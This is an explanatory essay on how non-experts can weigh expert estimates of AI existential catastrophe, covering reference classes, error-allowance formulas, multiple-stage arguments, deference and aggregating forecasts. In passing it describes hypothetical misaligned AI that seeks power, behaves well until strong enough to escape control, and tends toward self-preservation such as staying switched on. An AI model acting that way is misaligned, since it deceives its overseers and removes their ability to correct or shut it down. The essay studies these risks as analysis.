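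Several readers replied that Langosco had assumed the point in dispute. One wrote that nobody can conclude that failure is the default without a model of AI, and that sceptics reject that model. Another said that a very high estimate would obviously be justified if past accidents with new technology were a good reference class for existential catastrophe, but that sceptics doubt they are. A third compared worrying about AI to worrying about a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. Sceptics accept that such a bomb would be hard to defuse, but doubt that anyone can make the chemical or that it would react at all. Langosco agreed that his post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic that p(doom) is high.

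The rocket comparison also doesn't show that failure would be catastrophic. Most first launches may fail, but a failed rocket very rarely lands on a city. Likewise, an AI that doesn't do what its makers intended has failed in the same sense, but it takes more argument to show that it would then kill everyone.

Using more reference classes doesn't settle the matter either. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected "dozens or hundreds" by his own estimate and averaged them, using intuition to give some less weight. The average depends on those weights, and people who disagree about AI will choose different ones.

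So Langosco is right that complexity alone doesn't show that 99% is too high, but as his readers point out, he hasn't shown that 99% is reasonable. A layperson who raises the complexity objection also has to say something about AI itself, such as why the surprises could be good.

### "We know nothing, so it's 50%"

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Some people use it to argue that if we know nothing about whether humanity will survive advanced AI, each outcome should get 50%. The rule works for a die because the six faces are physically alike, but the future doesn't come divided into equal possibilities, so the answer changes with how someone divides it.

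If knowing nothing about the future means treating every outcome as equally likely, then dividing it into extinction, permanent disempowerment and everything else gives a p(doom) of two thirds. In an online discussion of the 50% argument, one participant instead divided the future by the number of people left alive, with every number from zero up to some maximum equally likely. With a maximum of ten billion, the chance that nobody is left is about one in ten billion. The participant's own maximum was the population of an intergalactic civilisation, which makes extinction even less likely. The participant also suggested giving each living person a separate 50% chance of surviving, so that about half of humanity lives and extinction is again practically impossible. The participant considered these bad arguments, and offered them because they have the same structure as the argument for 50%.

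Starting from ignorance, it's just as easy to reach a probability of doom near 100%. Someone else suggested, while calling it an oversimplification, that a person who is maximally uncertain about the future should expect the atoms of the solar system to end up in a random arrangement. Hardly any arrangements contain living people, so that person should be nearly certain of doom.

| How to divide the possibilities | Chance that humanity dies out |
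|---|---|
| Humanity survives or it doesn't | 50% |
| Each number of survivors is equally likely | almost 0% |
| Each arrangement of atoms is equally likely | almost 100% |

Cowen divided up the possibilities in a similar way in the post that Astral Codex Ten criticised. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that it shouldn't impress us much. Extinction looks unlikely as one item on a long list of futures, but it could also come about in many ways, and listing each of them separately would make it look more likely.

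Only the atoms argument matters for the experts, because a more careful version of it appears in arguments for doom. If an AI's aims were drawn at random from all possible aims, they would almost certainly have no place for people. But companies train an AI rather than drawing its aims at random. Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagree about whether training gets those aims close enough to ours, and neither can settle that by appealing to ignorance.

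### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A layperson can make a more modest correction for ignorance, and this one has a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked it out for safety reports on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to consider the possibility that it isn't:

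P = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Here s is the chance that the argument is sound, a is the probability of catastrophe if it is, and b is the probability of catastrophe if it isn't. In Ord and colleagues' illustration, there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. P comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They add that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates.

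Suppose an expert's argument, if sound, makes AI catastrophe 99% likely. A layperson thinks there's an 80% chance that the argument is sound and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it isn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%, which lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1. If she instead thought catastrophe was 99.9% likely if the argument is sound and 50% likely if it isn't, she would need to be more than 98% confident in the argument to reach an overall probability of 99%.

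An argument that would make catastrophe certain if sound still leaves room for doubt, because it might be unsound. For such an argument, the table gives the lowest value of b that supports each level of confidence.

| Chance that the argument is sound | b needed to be 95% sure | b needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 80% |

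A person who is 99% sure of doom, and who gives her main argument a 90% chance of being sound, has to think doom is at least 90% likely even if that argument is unsound. She might have other arguments that justify this, but it's reasonable to ask for them.

A layperson doesn't need to estimate a, since she can take the expert's word for it or generously set it to 100%. She can get some idea of s from how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, though mostly slips in rounding and copying. Whole theories fail as well. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age,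 at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the planet.

These figures make it hard to defend an s of 99.9% for any argument about future AI, but they don't rule out 99%. To lower s to 80%, a layperson has to judge that arguments about AI are much less reliable than published medical research. That judgement seems fair, since nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, but the error rates alone don't establish it.

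The value of b is the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for colliders, and one of their own cases shows why it matters. An American collider ran for five years under a flawed safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions so far, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw and corrected for it. They still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held up despite the flaw.

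For AI, b is small if the argument fails because AI never becomes capable enough to threaten anyone, but it could be large if the argument fails because the experts misjudged what the first dangerous AI would look like. Langosco describes a pessimist whose model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. He says the model is "almost certainly wrong" but still ends up at 90%. His s is close to zero, so the 90% is nearly all b. He thinks most surprises would make things worse, and gives a total of about 10% to the good ones, such as unexpectedly strict regulation or better ways of seeing what an AI is doing internally. Telling him that his model may be wrong won't change his mind, because he has already said so. A critic would have to argue that good surprises are more likely than he thinks.

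A layperson also has to check whether the expert has already made this correction. Langosco thinks people who state a high p(doom) usually have. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, whose p(doom) was a little over 90%, described the remainder as an allowance for being wrong about the whole picture. Applying the formula to that number would count the same doubt twice.

### Many steps and many routes

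Philosophers call an argument conjunctive if all of its steps must hold. A conclusion is disjunctive if it could come true in any of several ways, and each additional way makes it more likely. Both sides in the AI debate tend to describe their own conclusion as disjunctive.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that speed, mathematical skill or the ability to run on more hardware could each be enough to put an AI that does science far ahead of people. The AI would stay near human level for long only if it lacked all such advantages. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares makes the same kind of argument about the whole outcome, listing things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead, and the leading company has to be able to tell real solutions from fake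 ones. He puts ruin in our lifetimes at over 90%.

Multiplying the probabilities on such a list can give a badly wrong answer, which was Harms's complaint about the five-step estimate of 2.6%. LessWrong's page on the *multiple stage fallacy* has a well-known example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of winning. By late March Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, and so more likely to pass the last two.

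Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Yudkowsky's advice never to estimate probabilities this way goes too far. For example, a large jar might hold jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the other 99 are certain to be blue too. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times would wrongly give practically zero.

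Soares accepts that his list is partly like the jar. He thinks the items tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on how competent people are. So he says adding items can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A layperson can ignore the length of the list and ask how sure Soares should be that people aren't competent enough. His evidence includes the American government's response to covid, which a layperson can judge about as well as he can.

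A layperson can also look for missing steps. titotal, commenting on the post, objected that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain and doesn't list it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in about three days and overtook some 2,500 years of human play. But Go has fixed rules, and winning at it doesn't depend on supply chains. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that an AI that sought power would get it. An AI that outperforms the best individual humans may not outperform large organisations that have their own AI, and developing new technology takes laboratories, workers and time. Carlsmith expects that frightening accidents would lead to recalls and laws, as nuclear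 accidents did. He adds that these responses could fail if AI improves very fast, or if a misaligned system behaves well until it's strong enough not to need to.

People who argue that there are many routes to disaster can make their own version of Silver's mistake. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each route adds up to a large overestimate of the total. If ten separate routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but someone who gives each a reasonable-sounding 5% gets 50%. A route also counts only if it would lead to disaster. Someone who says that a shortage of time, a hard technical problem or a careless research culture would each be enough to doom us needs a separate argument for each.

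### One way of surviving can be enough

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual argument round by starting from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
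- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that tries to.

Doom requires all four ways of surviving to fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 10% chance of working gets a p(doom) of 66%. At 50% each it's 6.25%, and at 90% each it's 0.01%.

The person described as the pessimist gives each of the four ways of surviving a 10% chance, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 66%, still well below 95%. For that probability to reach 95% with four equal chances, each chance can be only about 1.3%. For it to reach 99%, each has to be about 0.25%.

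A layperson can use this argument without multiplying anything. If one of these things has a 10% chance of saving us, p(doom) can't be above 90%, however unlikely the others are to work and however closely they depend on one another. So to reject a p(doom) of 95%, she needs only one way of surviving that she can reasonably give more than a 5% chance. She still needs a reason for that figure, and barriers and bans don't count if the expert's claim is only about what happens once someone builds superintelligence. The time limit also matters, because a barrier or a ban is much more likely to last until 2100 than for the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

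Their method can also miss ways humanity could survive. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many powerful AI systems, none of them under human control, in which no single system can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in that world although nobody detects or disables anything. Such omissions make doom look too likely, so Dung treats this kind of estimate as an upper limit. An estimate that starts from ways of being destroyed, as Carlsmith's does, leaves out others and gives a lower limit. Dung recommends making both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

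### The same tests on near-certain optimists

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who had become sceptical about spending money to reduce existential risk, guessed in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million per year. This figure covers extinction from any cause but not disempowerment, so it isn't quite a p(doom), but it is far more extreme, in odds, than a 99.99% credence in catastrophe.

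Grilo's estimate is extreme, but that doesn't make it wrong. He started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of one in a million per year. He then divided by ten because people currently have tight control over AI development. If mammals are the right comparison, he needs hardly any further evidence. Someone objected that there was no significant technology for nearly all of those million years, and that the disappearance of the other human species after ours arrived might be a better guide. Langosco had the same dispute over reference classes with his readers, but here the optimist has to defend his choice.

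Suppose there's a 1% chance that mammals are the wrong comparison, and that in that case the risk is one in a thousand per year. By the formula, the total risk is then at least one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times Grilo's figure of one in ten million. He could still say that extinction in the next few years is very unlikely, but he couldn't defend that figure.

He also put the chance of the world economy growing by at least 30% in a single year before 2027 at 0.1%, and the chance of extinction if it did at 0.01%, which multiply to one in ten million. The second figure has the same problem as Silver's last two stages. If the economy did grow that fast, something Grilo had thought very unlikely would have happened, and his picture of AI would have turned out badly wrong. It would be odd for him to remain 99.99% sure that humanity was safe. If he allowed a 1% chance of extinction in that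 world, his total would again be one in 100,000.

The single-route test also works on optimists. LeCun's p(doom) of below 0.01% is about what Cappelen and colleagues get for their "strong optimist", who gives a 90% chance to each of the four ways of surviving, even after the earlier ones have failed. They consider this level of confidence unreasonable. A layperson can make the simpler argument that anyone who gives even one route to catastrophe a 1% chance of happening can't have a p(doom) of 0.01%.

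Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Some may have been rounding down. But if they meant exactly zero, no evidence could ever raise their credence, because multiplying odds of zero by any number gives zero.

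## How a non-expert can weigh experts who disagree

A layperson who can't judge the arguments about AI may still be able to judge the people who make them. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks how a person who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Judging experts on p(doom) is harder still, because the people who look most like experts give figures from below 0.01% to above 99%.

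### The case for deferring

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. Hardwig, a philosopher, believes that relativity is correct, but he struggled with freshman calculus and doubts he could ever follow the evidence. He thinks his belief is still reasonable because he has good reasons to think physicists have good reasons for theirs. Physicists rely on each other in the same way. One particle physics paper he discusses had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

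Hardwig concludes that a layperson can't rationally refuse to defer to someone she accepts as an expert. She can raise an objection, but only experts can tell whether it's good. If they dismiss it, she may have to accept that it's bad even though it still seems good to her. On this view, the calculus teacher who thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident should put the objection to him and accept his answer.

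Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson can refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He thinks these personal objections matter more for laypeople than for other experts, who can test the arguments directly. He also grants that when experts are divided, a layperson has no method for deciding whom to believe. He says she should then suspend belief or, if she has to believe something, accept that her basis for it isn't rational.

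Experts are divided about p(doom), so Hardwig's argument doesn't require anyone to adopt a credence of 99%. But a layperson who suspends belief hasn't concluded that 99% is too high.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further, arguing that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons and not just be added to them, as Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name. If the authority had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had reason to believe that instead. Such deference is justified when the layperson conscientiously judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own reflection than one she works out herself. Zagzebski counts even a thermometer as an authority in this sense, and few people average its reading with their own guess.

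In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a similar view and argues that it doesn't allow a layperson to reject an expert's judgement simply because it is outrageous. On this view, a layperson who has accepted Yampolskiy as her authority can't object that his 99.9% is ridiculous.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing one's reasons in this way has problematic results, including when people hold beliefs to different degrees. Suppose a layperson starts at 50% and her evidence takes her to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An authority who also started at 50% reaches 60% from completely different evidence. Together, the two bodies of evidence support odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is about 69%. If she replaces her own evidence with the authority's view, she stays at 60% and loses the support her evidence would have added.

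But the larger difficulty for p(doom) is choosing which expert to trust, because Yampolskiy is nearly certain of catastrophe and LeCun is nearly certain of safety.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert more than another without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
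- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but she can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other keeps failing to reply, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can also come from practice at debating. People who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe do well on this test against newcomers, as Gowers found when his objections turned out to have standard replies. But someone who has argued for a position for twenty years will usually have answers for a newcomer. Critics who already know the replies are more informative. Christiano and Carlsmith have both studied the arguments for years, and both have given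 probabilities of catastrophe far below 95%.

Goldman shows that counting experts, though it seems easier, can go badly wrong. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, even though each is just as reliable as he is. Once we know what one expert believes, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it's false.

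Suppose a layperson gives catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then predicts catastrophe, and he is three times as likely to predict it if it's coming as if it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A second expert who is equally reliable and worked independently would take her to 9 to 9, or 50%, by making the same prediction. If the second expert always follows the first, she should stay at 25%. She should also stay there if he follows the first only 80% of the time, as long as his chance of following doesn't depend on whether the first is right.

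Yudkowsky, Soares and Harms have all worked at MIRI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected experts. It may still count for something, because Goldman gives extra weight to a colleague who looks for flaws in an argument and then accepts it. The same caution applies to agreement among researchers who put the risk at 5%, since some of them may be repeating what everyone in their department assumes.

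Qualifications don't help a layperson choose between the two sides. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but their estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Goldman takes a qualification to mean that established experts think someone has learned the field's basic facts and methods. Experts can judge this for building neural networks, but researchers don't yet agree on the basic facts about controlling a superintelligence, so nobody can certify that someone else has learned them.

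Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to learn about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People at AI companies have an obvious reason to think that AI is safe enough to sell, while organisations that raise money to prevent a catastrophe give their staff a reason to think one is likely. Goldman adds that a whole research community can exaggerate its findings to win funding, which outsiders will find hard to detect. Amodei's estimate of 25% is harder to explain by self-interest because he runs a company that sells AI, although making a product sound dangerous may also make it sound powerful.

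Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can check it by looking up. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how. Nobody could see a record like that for predictions of human extinction, so a layperson has to use an expert's record on other questions, such as how fast AI would improve, and then judge how relevant it is to extinction.

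### The friend who gets the bill wrong

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher Christensen (2007) asks what you should do when someone as capable as you reaches a different answer. Suppose five of you split a dinner bill evenly with a 20% tip. You calculate in your head that each share is $43, and your friend gets $45. When the two of you have disagreed over many past dinners, you have been right equally often. Christensen thinks you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

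Before dinner, you would have said that if you and your friend disagreed, either of you was equally likely to be wrong. You also knew then that your own calculation would seem correct to you, so remembering that it did is no reason to stick with $43. Nothing has happened since to make your friend more likely to have made the mistake.

In another version of the story, your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can keep your answer almost unchanged, though he doesn't think being very sure is enough to justify that. In an imaginary lottery with a million tickets, you have to add up three long numbers on a ticket to see whether it won. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and conclude that it lost, as nearly all tickets do. Then your friend adds them up and says it won. You were more than 99.999% sure, but now you should be much less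 sure, because your friend adds as well as you do.

The difference is that you can check $450 against the total. That check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend has apparently not made it. It also doesn't depend on your own calculation of $43, so you aren't dismissing your friend merely for disagreeing with you.

To dismiss a 99% chance of doom in the same way, a layperson needs a check that is more reliable than the expert's argument, and some reason to think the expert hasn't made it. "No technology has ever killed everyone" is true but doesn't qualify, because it doesn't limit what a new technology could do the way a total limits a share of the bill, and the experts have heard it many times. "Your argument might be mistaken" is better, since it applies to any argument, but some experts have already allowed for it. The closest equivalent to checking the total is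 finding that an expert's own numbers are inconsistent, as in Carlsmith's test, and that may only lower 99% to 96%.

Christensen mentions in a footnote that even $450 could be right, if someone had quietly ordered a very expensive bottle of wine and you had misread the total. People who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe think the layperson has similarly overlooked superintelligence. If your friend had acknowledged what the total looked like but asked you to check the wine, it would be unreasonable not to check.

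So 99% isn't absurd in the way that $450 is. To rule out 99% the way the total rules out $450, a layperson would need background knowledge about AI, such as good evidence that people could always switch off a dangerous system. Someone who dismisses all talk of extinction as science fiction doesn't have that knowledge either. A feeling that the number is silly might be a reason to look for a mistake, but it doesn't show that there is one.

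Christensen's diners are also equals, but a layperson isn't the equal of someone who has studied AI for years, so her rough estimate should count for less than a diner's. The views of other experts give her a better reason to change her mind, if she can work out who those experts are.

### Who the experts are

Machine-learning researchers know how people build AI systems. Safety researchers know the arguments about what aims those systems might have and whether anyone could control them. Forecasters know how to turn messy evidence into probabilities. Their estimates of the risk from AI differ greatly. The median was 5% among the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 and 0.38% among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

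Goldman distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions. The primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as whether AI will kill everyone. The secondary questions are about what evidence and arguments exist and what other researchers think of them. An expert in the full sense knows many true answers to both. An expert in a weaker sense knows the evidence and arguments well, even if they are wrong about the primary questions. An outsider can find out who is an expert on p(doom) in the weaker sense but not yet in the full sense, because nobody knows the answer to the primary question yet.

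Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how many AI experts know the arguments for AI risk. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, but he didn't ask for their p(doom).

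Many of them didn't know the basic vocabulary. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is central to the case for doom, but 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The table gives each group's average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

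| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
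| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagree much more about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI than about whether it would try to preserve itself. Even people in industry thought, on average, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% agreed, although 43% also agreed that the risks are overstated.

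The respondents who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments, rather than because they have considered and rejected them. If so, a layperson should give less weight to their low estimates. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence knows far more than the layperson about how AI works, but is in much the same position on this question.

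But people may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to read about how to reduce it. Priests know more theology than atheists on average, but that doesn't show that atheists would believe in God if they knew more. One of the terms Field tested, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, so the questions partly measured how much people had read of one pessimistic circle's work.

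An experiment in the same survey could have helped decide between these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. If unfamiliarity keeps experts calm, the warnings should have made them more worried. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

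The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. The safety researchers' averages all appear to be multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also attended. A layperson can reasonably conclude that many AI experts haven't studied the case for doom, but not that studying it would bring their estimates of the risk anywhere near 95%.

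### Selection effects

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks the case for doom seems stronger than it is because of who studies AI risk and what they look for. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for worrying about AI, and that no community has worked as hard to find arguments against worrying.

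He quotes a discussion within his forecasting group, Samotsvety, that compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Someone who defends Christianity full-time will have an answer to every common objection, and will notice that most critics have never heard those answers. This makes Christianity seem to have the better arguments, even to a fair-minded reader. It would happen whether or not Christianity were true, because far more people work full-time on defending it than on refuting it.

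Someone who hears the case for AI doom and thinks the chance is one in a million will probably go and do something else. Such people include neuroscientists who doubt that bigger neural networks will be enough, and engineers who find progress in their field slow. They might give poor reasons if pressed on the spot, but their case might be much stronger if they had spent years developing it.

Someone in another online discussion illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 500 against, and a community has found 25 of those for and 5 of those against. A visitor who reads everything the community has written will see five times as much evidence for doom as against it, even though there is ten times as much evidence against doom as for it.

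Sempere also distrusts some of the social pressure to worry about AI. He has noticed that people tend to become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, and points out that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt all sorts of beliefs, true or not. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% and thinks that 70% or 80% within our lifetimes is probably wrong. He admits that he is partly arguing against views that a particular circle held between 2016 and 2019, and that there may be nobody who still holds them.

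One good objection to this is that arguments for a view can also pile up because the view is correct. It's easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it's flat, and that isn't a sign of bias. Sempere's group accepted a similar point, noting that defenders of evolution also have long lists of answers to creationists.

One of Sempere's readers thought that critics had put in plenty of effort, but that it was shallower, like the effort people make to win an argument in the office. The reader also said that the imbalance matters less now that the subject is older. If people have already found a thousand arguments, there are probably few important ones left, and anyone can read and judge the existing ones. Finally, the reader thought that social pressure is stronger outside the community, where it discourages belief in catastrophe because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds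 like science fiction.

The objection about old arguments is less useful to a layperson, who can't easily judge a thousand of them. Selection gives her a good reason not to be very impressed that most people who study AI risk full-time think the risk is high. She should also be careful with the low estimates, because machine-learning researchers are a selected group too. People who expect AI to kill everyone are unlikely to spend their careers making it more powerful.

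If people who already worry about AI are more likely to specialize in its risks, there will be many worried specialists whether the real risk is 1% or 99%. Their number is therefore weaker evidence of a high risk, but this selection effect doesn't show that an estimate of 99% is wrong.

### Combining the numbers

A layperson who can't choose between the experts might average their estimates. Suppose nine experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% and one puts it at 99%. The ordinary average is (9 × 5% + 99%) / 10, or 14.4%. The expert at 99% contributes 9.9 of those 14.4 percentage points.

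Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Multiply the ten experts' odds together and take the tenth root. An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 99% is 99 to 1, so the result is

(1/19)^0.9 × 99^0.1 ≈ 0.112

Odds of 0.112 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 10%. The two methods give fairly similar answers here, but extreme estimates affect them very differently.

| The ten experts' estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
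|---|---|---|
| Nine at 5%, one at 99% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Nine at 5%, one at 99.99% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Nine at 5%, one at 99.999999% | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Eight at 5%, one at 99%, one at 0.01% | 13.9% | 5.6% |

Which of Yampolskiy's reported figures is right barely affects the ordinary average, but with the geometric mean, a few extra nines that someone may have typed carelessly can triple the result. An optimist can have even more influence, because if one expert says exactly 0, as some of the tournament's participants did, the geometric mean is 0 whatever the other nine experts think.

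Both calculations give every expert equal weight. This assumes that the experts are equally reliable, are answering the same question, and formed their views independently enough to count as separate opinions. All three assumptions are doubtful for p(doom), and a lack of independence alone can change the answer a lot. If the nine experts at 5% are all repeating one person's opinion, there are only two separate opinions, 5% and 99%. Their ordinary average is 52%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 70%. Adding eight close followers of the pessimist to the original ten would also raise the average without adding any evidence.

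Equal weighting can reward exaggeration too. One person whose own estimate was near 5% described deferring to the pessimists "at a discount". This person found the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive, arrived at a middling probability, and then lowered it because of worries like Sempere's. The person also noticed that if many people do this, pessimists have a reason to state higher numbers than they believe, to offset the discount.

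A layperson can learn from these calculations without accepting 10% or 14% as the right answer. To reach 95% by combining opinions like these, she would have to give the pessimist nearly all the weight, about 96% in a weighted arithmetic average of 5% and 99%. She would need a strong reason to trust one expert that much more than everyone else, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence don't provide one here.

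### Yudkowsky's reply to deference

Yudkowsky argues against lowering one's p(doom) because others disagree. He says his way of forming beliefs makes it possible for him to notice if he is doomed. Every doomed world, even an obviously doomed one, would contain "a chorus of people claiming we're not doomed", so if he always let them reassure him, he could never find out.

He is right that the mere existence of people who deny the danger is no evidence against it. If such people would exist whether or not humanity was doomed, seeing them shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. Never believing in a disaster until all the experts agree would also be a terrible rule.

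But how many experts agree, and who they are, can still be evidence. Suppose most AI researchers would give low estimates of the risk in 90% of the worlds where AI turns out fine, but in only 45% of the worlds where it kills everyone, because in the rest they would have seen the danger. Finding that most do give low estimates then halves the odds of doom. Someone at 99% should drop only to 98%, while a layperson at 50% should drop to 33%. So the same disagreement can change a layperson's estimate a great deal and Yudkowsky's hardly at all, if he already has very strong evidence of his own.

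The reply also applies to pessimists. A world where AI turns out fine would probably still contain some intelligent people who were certain of doom, and a sound method has to let someone in that world notice that she's safe. If a layperson ignores the optimists because they would exist either way, she should ignore the pessimists for the same reason, and then she has learned nothing from either group.

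Yudkowsky can avoid this problem by examining the arguments directly, but an outsider who relies on experts because she can't do that can only compare two groups of experts who each agree among themselves. Evidence that depends on which group is right would help her, such as whether people who start out neutral and study the question carefully tend to end up on one side. The 2022 tournament was a small test of this, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

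Like Harms, one defender of the pessimists thought that outsiders and insiders could reasonably hold different credences. But the defender also said that people's predictions get narrower the longer they follow any line of argument, even a wrong one. If so, an outsider can't tell from an expert's confidence alone whether the expert is following the right line of argument.

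## How often people who are nearly certain turn out to be right

A layperson who can't tell whether an expert is right can still find out how often people this sure about other things have been right. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s, mostly with quiz questions.

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes the best-known experiments, which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977 as *Knowing with Certainty*. People answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. For each, they gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time.

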